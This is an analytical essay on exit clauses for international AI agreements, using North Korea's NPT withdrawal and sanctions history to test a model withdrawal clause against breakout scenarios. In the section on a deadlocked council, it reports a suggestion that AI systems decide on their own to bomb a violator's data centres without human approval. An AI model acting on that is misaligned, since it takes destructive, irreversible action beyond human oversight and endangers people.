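| 2371 | August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | Coal and iron exports |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Textile exports, natural gas, limits on oil and on workers abroad |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Long-range missile test | Tighter oil limits, workers to go home by 2019 |

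The Council did not ban coal exports outright until almost eleven years after North Korea's first nuclear test. The September 2017 resolution capped refined petroleum at 2 million barrels a year, when North Korea was using about 4.5 million, according to paulmusgrave.info's *UN Sanctions Against North Korea, 2017* (2017). The United States said in its statement on that resolution, "We are done trying to prod the regime to do the right thing." The new aim was to cut off the fuel and money for the weapons programme, but by then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests.

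#### What they cost

South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's economy shrank by 4.5 per cent in 2020 and kept shrinking for the next two years, according to NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026). North Korea had closed its borders because of the pandemic, so these figures cannot show how much of the damage came from sanctions. Growth has exceeded 3 per cent in every year since 2023. The economy is now larger than in 2017, when the toughest sanctions began, according to Yonhap's *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026).

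Russia is one reason for the recovery. It has given North Korea money, food and energy in return for troops and munitions for the war in Ukraine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*. North Korea is still very poor, with an income per person one twenty-eighth of South Korea's.

#### How enforcement weakened

Trade sanctions depend on many governments to enforce them, and some never actively did. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* counted 110 states that had told the Council how they were carrying out the March 2016 resolution, but only 60 for the December 2017 resolution. Part of the difference may be because states had less time to report on the later one.

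On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The sanctions themselves remain in force, as Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

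Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since formed their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that workers abroad earned North Korea's government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Every country should have sent these workers home by 2019. The team puts their number between 35,600 and 101,280, most of them in China, and describes a Russian scheme that disguises workers as students. China and Russia are not members, so the team can publicise violations but has little influence where most of them occur.

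Banned coal exports have also recovered. A South Korean human rights group counted large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports and found 3,756 in 2025, up from 783 in 2019 (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The count includes ships with other cargo, and the period spans both the pandemic and the veto, so it does not show how much the loss of the panel contributed. The group also found that sanctioned ships made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019.

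#### The arsenal today

North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). SIPRI's estimate a year earlier was 50. President Trump put the number at 57 in August 2026, and South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers the next day that it was 80 to 120 (CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026)). *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a think tank's estimate that is higher still.

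North Korea's nuclear production is growing. Satellite images show a large new building site beside the main reactor at Yongbyon. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, links the site to Kim Jong Un's call for more nuclear material. In October, a North Korean spokesperson said sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

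### Why late penalties are weak

Deterring a breakout with penalties is easier than reversing one, because after a breakout the government has already paid for the weapon and relies on it for its safety. Other governments also have fewer ways to increase the pressure, because using force against a nuclear-armed state is far more dangerous. The sanctions on North Korea may have slowed its programme or discouraged other states from following its example, but they did not reverse the breakout.

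Starting penalties earlier is not always better. When the reactor consortium stopped its oil shipments in December 2002, North Korea lost the last benefit it was receiving and had little reason to hold back.

An AI agreement could avoid both problems by stating the penalties in advance and removing benefits in steps. The penalties would begin when a departing member missed a deadline for handing over its chips or shut out inspectors, and would end when it complied. A member that had given notice but met every deadline would face no penalty, so it would have a reason to keep cooperating.

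### Who decides on penalties

The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. The top tier therefore decides whether to punish a lower-tier state that tries to join it. Any of the five can veto a penalty, so a state that leaves the treaty needs the support of only one of them to avoid Council penalties.

That friend's interests can change. Russia supported the sanctions for years, then began buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The American representative said that Russia had vetoed the panel's renewal because the panel had started to report Russia's own violations. Russia replied that the panel was biased and that the sanctions had achieved none of their aims. China argued that sanctions should not be "set in stone". Their criticism of the results had merit, but ending the monitoring made the sanctions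 easier to break and brought a settlement no closer.

The veto ended the panel because the panel's mandate expired every year. The sanctions have no end date, so removing them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Russia had proposed that all the sanctions should lapse after a year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let Russia end them with a veto too. An AI agreement should therefore set no end date for its penalties or its monitors' mandate. To answer China's objection, it could specify exactly what a country that leaves must do to have the penalties lifted.

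A better voting rule would solve only part of the problem, because a government can also break sanctions it has voted for. Trade bans on North Korea depend on China and Russia policing their own borders. Penalties are more dependable when fewer people have to carry them out. A joint lab could, on its own, cut off a departing member's access to its models. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But the governments that host these companies would gain great power over the agreement and would need to commit in advance to applying its penalties.

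### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with a blocked council by letting each member act without its permission. Article XII covers what they call Protective Actions and works as follows:

1. A member has credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the draft's rules, or is about to. The target can be a member, a former member or a state that never joined.
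2. Except in an emergency, the member tries milder measures first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
3. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware and facilities by military force. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical.
4. It publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, either at the start or as soon as security permits.
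5. It stops when the coalition certifies that the project has ended, when the target verifiably gives up the assets, or when it decides for itself that the threat is over.
6. Other members may not retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can punish misuse.

#### The reasons for it

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a state must not be able to escape the ban by leaving the treaty or refusing to join. They expect governments that understand the danger to use force against such a project whether or not a treaty mentions force. Stating the threat in the treaty makes it clearer to anyone tempted to start such a project. It also lets the drafters limit the use of force, including by banning states from using the article as a pretext for conquest or regime change.

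They cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state after it has left a treaty, and they cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents for using force. Resolution 1718 is a good precedent for sanctions but not for military strikes, since Paulus and Müller show that the Security Council took care not to authorise force. The other three cases show that states do attack weapons programmes, but their results are less encouraging. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors no longer knew where Iran's uranium was.

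#### Escalation

Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a state outside the treaty has made no such promise. If it had nuclear weapons or powerful allies, a strike on one of its data centres could start a war. It is also unclear whether the strike would be legal. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it also allows a state to strike first. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

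The threat could also fail to reassure members that keep the rules. MIRI acknowledges that a state may rush to finish a superintelligence project if it thinks it can do so before others stop it. Members that doubted sabotage would work might then leave the agreement and join the race.

#### Misuse as a pretext

The attacking state decides whether its evidence is credible and whether the target "imminently intends" to break the rules. The Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, acts by unanimous consensus. The United States or China could therefore attack a weaker state and then veto any finding against itself, just as it could veto punishment of a client state.

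A two-tier agreement would make this worse. The MIRI draft forbids all its members from building superintelligence, so the United States would be enforcing a rule it had also accepted. With a joint lab, the top tier could bomb a junior member for work the lab was also doing. To justify this, the lab's members would have to show that a project outside their control was much more dangerous than their own, and junior members would want someone else to judge that.

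The independent panel could rule on the grounds for exit before any use of force, with a deadline of perhaps 72 hours. A very large training run usually takes weeks, so the delay would seldom affect whether an attack succeeded. It would matter more if the project was close to finishing or could move its chips.

#### Leaving early or hiding

A state that expects to be attacked after giving notice of withdrawal has a reason to prepare its breakout in secret first. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, the Iranian member of parliament, recommended this order when he said that Iran should leave the NPT only once it had a nuclear weapon. A register of chip locations also becomes more dangerous to a member when other states may lawfully bomb the listed sites.

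Article XII applies to both members and non-members, so leaving early would not remove the threat of attack. But a government might want to leave before the other members had located all its chips or fitted them with licences. It would be more likely to stay if it knew that honest conduct would protect it from attack, so the agreement could rule out force against any member that had given notice of withdrawal but was admitting inspectors and surrendering its chips on schedule.

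### Giving members reasons to stay

A member that benefits from the agreement every year loses those benefits if it leaves, even if other governments can't agree on a punishment. North Korea never received many such benefits. It had joined the NPT to obtain reactors, but they were never delivered, so it could leave without losing a working power station.

#### Access to chips

Under the MIRI draft, members can normally buy AI chips from one another and use them under supervision, while non-members normally cannot buy them. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips over the internet or using the coalition's models. MIRI also suggests giving poorer countries technical help and banning imports of AI services from non-members.

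One of the draft's authors has argued that this would make withdrawal unattractive, because a country inside the agreement would have chips to run existing AI models, while a country outside it would have no chips or would risk having its projects disrupted. The author assumes that at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence and are working to keep chips from outsiders. The author has little confidence in the draft's particular withdrawal terms, which would be heavily negotiated and are outside the team's expertise.

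The argument works well for a country that imports its chips and wants AI mainly for its economy. It is weaker for one that makes its own chips, or that thinks superintelligence would be worth more than everything it would lose. The penalty may also take effect too slowly. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country that left and kept its stock would feel a ban on new chips gradually. A breakout might take it only months. Access to chips is therefore a good reason to stay, but losing that access is a slow penalty unless the country also has to give up the chips it already has.

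#### Access to the joint lab's models

If the lab ran its models on its own computers and never handed over the weights, a junior member would lose access to them on the day it left. Hospitals, companies and government offices that relied on the models would notice at once, and their complaints would put pressure on the government to stay.

But that pressure also gives the lab power over members that do not want to leave. The lab could threaten to cut off a country's service during a dispute over trade or foreign policy. To prevent this, the agreement could guarantee service until a member's exit takes effect, unless the panel finds a serious violation. It could also require the lab to compensate the member for any wrongful interruption.

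#### A share of the lab's returns

Members could also receive a share of the lab's earnings, paid after a delay. Suppose a junior member's share is $2 billion a year and the lab pays each year's share five years later (both figures are invented). After five years of membership, the member is always owed $10 billion. If it breaks the cap or leaves without giving up its chips, it loses that money and its future share.

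The delayed payments work like a deposit, except that the member doesn't have to put up any cash. An independent bank should hold them, because otherwise the lab's leading members could keep the money by accusing a junior member of cheating. A member that left because the lab had broken its promises would receive the full amount.

Losing even a $10 billion deposit will not deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting military superiority. The lab might also earn little, especially if its members used it for safety research and sold few of its models.

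#### Security guarantees

Many governments would accept a cap only if they believed the joint lab would protect them. The lab could share tools for defending against cyberattacks, help any member whose data centres came under attack, and promise not to use its systems against members. West Germany and Italy relied on a similar bargain when they joined the NPT under NATO's protection.

A security guarantee is only as reliable as the state that gives it. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Doubts about allies are now affecting nuclear policy elsewhere. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, want arrangements with France and Britain to supplement their reliance on American nuclear weapons.

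Help already in place is worth more to a junior member of an AI agreement than a promise of help later. Defensive software running on the member's networks would keep working for a time even if the lab changed its policy. Placing some of the member's staff in the lab would give it some warning of a change, but would also spread knowledge that a member that left could take home.

### Paying a member to suspend its notice

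When a member gives notice of withdrawal, the others may be tempted to offer it benefits to stay. The United States did this with North Korea in 1993 and 1994, and American critics warned that other states would copy North Korea.

No other state has given notice under the NPT since then, so the warning has not come true in its simplest form. One reason may be that few members could make such a threat believable. A state needs sensitive nuclear plants before others will pay it not to use them, so a payment may encourage states to build up their capabilities long before any notice. North Korea itself used withdrawal to seek concessions again in January 2003, when it asked for a non-aggression treaty. Iranian politicians have also used withdrawal bills to apply pressure, though Iran has its own reasons for seeking an end to attacks and sanctions.

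A sensible payment to keep one member from leaving can become a bad policy if it prompts others to threaten exit. Suppose that one member's exit would cost the others 20 and that a payment of 5 would prevent it. Paying saves them 15. But if four more members that had not meant to leave then give notice to get the same payment, the total comes to 25, which is more than the first member's exit would have cost.

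An AI agreement could make false threats to leave less rewarding by requiring that any new benefit for a member that has given notice go to every junior member. With ten junior members, the payment of 5 would cost 50, so the others would refuse it, and a bluffing member would know this in advance. Regular benefits could continue during the notice period, but the bank would hold the member's share of the lab's returns until the member either left properly or revoked its notice.

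Members with a real complaint need a way to raise it without threatening to leave. If the lab has withheld a promised model, the panel should be able to order compensation even if the member has not given notice. The member would then gain nothing extra by giving it. Settling complaints early would also be easier than negotiating a few days before an exit takes effect.

A strict ban on special payments would have ruled out the Agreed Framework, which halted North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. But under that deal, North Korea received oil while keeping its reactor and spent fuel. The members could therefore allow an exception by a two-thirds vote, provided they paid in instalments and the leaver gave up equipment with each one.

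## Worked example: a capped AI developer's government gives notice

Three proposals for governing advanced AI would create junior members but contain little about how a member could leave. This example adds an exit clause and tests it on three governments that give notice on the same day.

### Three proposals with junior members

#### Forethought's international project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later.

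The note ends with a draft treaty in plain English, which also appears in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model could not take over much of the work of AI research. The cap is loose compared with those in other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight others. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

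A junior member would keep its own data centres and staff, and could buy the most advanced chips. It would receive a share of the profits and some votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so a country that joined later would host none of it.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal article, so a member that wanted to leave would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's default rules. The treaty would be an interim arrangement, which the parties would replace within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

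A country that withdrew honestly might lose fairly little. Countries outside the project that stay under the cap count as "in good standing". They receive part of the profits and can buy access to some models, and members promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The withdrawing country would mainly lose the right to buy advanced chips and the influence that comes with membership. A country that trained above the cap without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

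#### Belfield's chip agreement and allied project

In Belfield's joint project, the American government would probably make the decisions after informing and consulting its allies. The allies' main protection would be that they "could always withdraw participation". Belfield does not set a notice period or any duties for an ally that leaves.

How the project delivers its models determines what an ally could take with it when it leaves. Belfield describes two methods. Users in every member country could access a central copy over the internet, or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, much as a central enrichment plant ships reactor fuel to power stations. Under the second method, inspectors would have to monitor the licensed organisations for copying and dangerous further training.

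Belfield also argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. But a withdrawing government with a short breakout time would complete its breakout before its stockpiled chips became uncompetitive.

#### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, recommends Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how each country moves its chips into data centres that the other can inspect, and how the two then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Other countries join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The ceiling also binds the United States and China, so the tiers differ mainly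 in who sets it.

The scenario is a year-by-year story, not a treaty text. If one of the two powers breaks the deal, the other is supposed to destroy its data centres. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of that. In one episode, the American and Chinese leaders "bargain and threaten" over whether to ban a new training method. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited critics to propose something better. An observer country with a complaint would be in a weak position under such a system because it has little to threaten with.

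### A model exit clause

The clause below is for an agreement with a joint lab and capped national developers. It combines the choices from the earlier sections and adds a freeze on buying chips during the notice period.

1. A member may withdraw by sending the depositary a written notice with its reasons.
2. Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after the depositary receives the notice. The period is four months if the independent panel has confirmed that the joint lab broke a promise to the member, or that an attack destroyed the member's data centres.
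3. Only days on which inspectors have full access count towards the period. Days lost because of an attack on the member also count. If the member suspends or revokes its notice, the notice lapses.
4. From the day of notice, the member acquires no more AI chips. It hands its largest clusters to a neutral custodian within three months and its other chips before exit, and the custodian pays the market price. A member with a confirmed complaint may keep one third of its chips, under monitoring that continues after exit.
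5. Withdrawal does not take effect until the inspectors certify the handover. If they refuse without naming a missing item within 30 days, the panel issues the certificate.
6. The member remains responsible for earlier violations. An open case stops the notice period for up to six months, or for as long as the member denies inspectors access.
7. Until exit, the member keeps its access to the lab's models and its chip licences, unless the panel finds a violation. If the member refuses inspectors entry, the panel rules within 72 hours.
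8. A finding by the panel stands unless two thirds of the members reject it within 30 days.
9. From notice until exit or revocation, an independent bank holds the member's share of the lab's returns. Any new benefit for a member that has given notice goes to every junior member, unless two thirds of the members agree to an exception.

### The assumptions

All the numbers in the example are assumptions. The cap is 10²⁷ operations, as in Forethought's draft, and breakout means training a model with ten times as many. Each chip performs like an Nvidia H100 running at half speed. The forbidden run then takes:

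- 12 months with 640,000 chips;
- 6 months with 1.3 million chips;
- 4 months with 1.9 million chips.

The first two breakout times are close to the catch-up times in Gan's model at the start of a pause and after two years. The third is close to the 4.4 months the follower needs if it has as much computing power as the leader from the start.

The response delay is the time the other members need to agree on a response and carry it out. It is two months in the quick case and six in the slow one. Training time depends only on the number of chips, so a leaver with a tenth of its chips takes ten times as long.

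### Three governments give notice on 1 January 2030

Each government starts with 1.3 million chips, and so with a breakout time of six months.

| Date | The cheater | The wronged member | The bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2029 | Secretly starts a forbidden six-month run | Complains to the panel that the lab has withheld a promised model | Keeps to the cap |
| 29 December 2029 | Refuses inspectors entry to a data centre | Has won its case, but the lab still withholds the model | Keeps to the cap |
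| 1 January 2030 | Gives notice; the panel finds a violation | Gives notice | Gives notice and asks for a larger share of the lab's returns |
| 31 March 2030 | Is one day from finishing, if its chips still work | Has handed over its largest clusters | Revokes its notice to keep its clusters |
| 1 May 2030 | Is still a member, because its notice period has not started | Leaves with a third of its chips | Is still a member |

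#### The cheater

A government that is close to breakout has little reason to announce its exit. This one does so because inspectors have demanded access, and giving notice lets it present its refusal as part of a lawful withdrawal. North Korea first gave notice after a similar demand.

The clause denies the cheater a lawful exit date but does not stop the training run, which is already half complete on 1 January. Members that take two months to respond act on 1 March, a month before the run ends, while those that take six months act on 1 July, three months after it ends.

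Chip licensing would delay the run. Suppose nine tenths of the cheater's chips need licences, which expire on the day the panel finds the violation. The remaining three months of work would take 30 months on the other tenth of the chips, so the run would end in July 2032.

#### The wronged member

This government has kept to its cap and let inspectors in throughout. The panel has confirmed its complaint, so it can leave four months after giving notice. With a third of its chips, it would need 18 months for a forbidden run. If it started on the day it left, it would finish on 1 November 2031, 22 months after its notice. The other members have enough time to respond even with a six-month delay, and the government can keep running its public services.

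#### The bargainer

The bargainer does not want to leave. It hopes the others will offer it something before the exit date, but the rule on new benefits discourages them from doing so. Its losses rise sharply at the end of March, when it must hand over its largest clusters, so it revokes its notice on 31 March.

Until that day, the bluff has only kept the member from buying new chips for three months and delayed its share of the returns. It could try again the next year. To discourage this, the freeze on buying chips could last a full year from the notice, even if the member revokes the notice. But a government that had honestly changed its mind would face the same freeze.

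The clause works less well against a member that makes something the lab needs. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A for treating Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues, and expects such countries to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Forethought's note lists threats they could make, such as refusing to supply the United States with chip-making machines or supplying China instead. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, taking away its chips would be a poor response. The agreement would need supply contracts that continue after a member leaves, though a government might break those too.

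### Which combinations leave time to act

The table shows how many months the other members have to spare after their response delay. A negative number means the response comes too late. Only the last column includes the handover of chips, so the other columns show what notice achieves by itself. The honest leaver starts its forbidden run on the day it leaves, and the cheater starts three months before giving notice.

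| Breakout time | Response delay | Honest leaver, others act at once (notice of 3 / 4 / 12 / 24 months) | Honest leaver, others wait until exit | Cheater | Cheater, 90% of chips disabled on first day of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 13 / 14 / 22 / 34 | 10 | 7 | 88 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 / 10 / 18 / 30 | 6 | 3 | 84 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 / 8 / 16 / 28 | 4 | 1 | 28 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 / 4 / 12 / 24 | 0 | −3 | 24 |
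| 4 | 2 | 5 / 6 / 14 / 26 | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 / 2 / 10 / 22 | −2 | −5 | 4 |

If the others start work on the day of the notice, they have enough time in all 24 combinations, with only a month to spare in the tightest case. If they wait until the withdrawal takes effect, the length of the notice makes no difference, and a six-month delay is too long for a four-month breakout. The handover of chips is useful because it gives governments something lawful to do during the notice period, when the leaver has broken no rule.

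Against the cheater, 24 months' notice works no better than three months', and the other parties respond too late in three of the six rows. Disabling nine tenths of the cheater's chips on the first day would give them enough time in every row, but disabling half would not. With half its chips disabled, the cheater with a four-month breakout would need two more months instead of one, so a quick response would arrive with no time to spare and a slow one would arrive four months too late. Disabling chips does nothing if the cheater has already finished.

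The results in the column for members who wait depend on the freeze on buying chips. Without it, a leaver could use 24 months' notice to cut its breakout time from 12 months to about six, as in Gan's model. Members with a two-month delay would then have four months to spare instead of ten.

Breakout could also become far quicker than four months. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what happens if governments hold back AI software while the stock of chips keeps growing. In Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take two weeks in 2033 and less than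 a day in 2040.

Those figures describe the leading powers, and a junior member with fewer chips would be slower. But if a junior member's breakout time fell to two weeks, members with a six-month delay would be too late under three or four months' notice, even if they acted at once. With twelve months' notice, they would have six and a half months to spare. A long notice period is therefore most valuable when breakout is very short, provided the leaver is honest.

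### Where the clause fails

#### The leaver already has the weights

The breakout times assume that the leaver must itself train the forbidden model. If it already has a copy of the lab's best model, it reaches that level immediately, and the table applies only to the next model. Belfield's second method of delivery, which places licensed copies in each country, creates this risk. Central hosting avoids most of it, though it may be slower for users.

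Forethought's project would encrypt the weights, give each founder part of the key, and unlock the weights only if two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. One departing founder could not unlock the model with its part alone. But if four left and withheld their parts, the other five could no longer open the lab's own models. The lab should make a new set of key parts whenever a founder gives notice.

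Published methods cannot be taken back either. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms, and the members then ban those they consider too dangerous to use. A country that left could start using the banned algorithms immediately.

#### The leaver has a patron in the top tier

In Forethought's draft, enforcement needs two thirds of the votes and the United States has 52 per cent, so it could block any action against a friendly government that withdrew. The model clause avoids this by letting a panel's finding stand unless two thirds of the members reject it, but this works only if each member has one vote. With Forethought's shares, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough to reject any finding that the lab had broken its promises.

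A patron can also help without voting. It could rent the leaver 640,000 chips in its own data centres. A leaver that had handed over everything would then have a breakout time of 12 months again. The agreement could make this rental a violation by the patron, but then the members would have to act against one of the states that run the lab.

As one possible check, Forethought suggests giving the leaders of every founding member access to shut-off switches for the project's data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse, and suggests a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

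#### The council cannot decide

If the panel or the council never reaches a decision, the response delay has no end, and every row of the table fails. This weakness is central to Plan A. The post on dry tinder points out that if the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. China might prefer to race, or might hesitate for a few days and lose its chance. The post suggests letting reliable AI systems decide, and bomb the data centres of a country that broke the treaty without waiting for human approval.

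Letting chip licences run out is a milder automatic response, and the members could reverse it after a mistake. But under the model clause, licences continue until the panel finds a violation, so if the panel is split, the cheater finishes its training run on 1 April. If licences instead stopped unless the panel renewed them, a split panel would shut down the wronged member's data centres as well as the cheater's.

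A compromise is to keep one third of the chips licensed while the panel is divided. The cheater's remaining three months of work would then take nine months, until 1 October 2030, so members that take six months to act would still act in time. A cheater with a four-month breakout would have only one month of work left on 1 January, which the compromise would stretch to three months. That is enough time for a quick response but not a slow one.

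### Where the clause wrongs an honest leaver

The wronged member did well in the example because the panel had confirmed its complaint before the member gave notice. If the panel did not rule until June 2030, the member would have to give notice on its own judgment and hand over its largest clusters by the end of March. By the time the member won its case, the custodian might have sold the chips the member was entitled to keep.

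The custodian could store a third of the chips until the panel rules. That third is worth roughly $13 billion at about $31,000 a chip, the price of an H100 in 2025. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value in a year, storing them for six months would cost about $2 billion. Leaving them sealed in the member's data centres would be cheaper, but a government could break the seals.

Paying for the chips costs more. Two thirds of the member's stock would come to about $27 billion, and if the custodian could resell the used chips for only half of that, the other members would lose more than $13 billion. But if they took the chips without paying, they would be confiscating property from a government that had kept every rule.

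If inspectors opened a case by mistake, they could also delay an honest member's exit from 1 January to 1 July 2031. Shortening the six-month limit would reduce that delay but give inspectors less time to find a real violation. Disabling every departing member's chips on the first day of notice would be much harsher. If each chip earned $2 an hour, a member with 1.3 million chips would lose about $7.5 billion over four months, and its hospitals and companies would lose services they rely on.

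An expensive exit may do the most harm to junior members that never leave. The allies in Belfield's project have no formal vote, but the American government has to keep its decisions broadly acceptable to them because they could otherwise leave. Making exit expensive weakens that threat. If leaving costs a member $13 billion, the lab can withhold benefits worth slightly less than that and still expect the member to stay.

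Compensation ordered by the panel would help, but giving junior members a real vote on how the lab treats them would be a more direct remedy. Forethought gave the United States a majority because it doubts the country would accept less influence. A vote that protected junior members could therefore lead the United States, the country the project most needs, to stay out.
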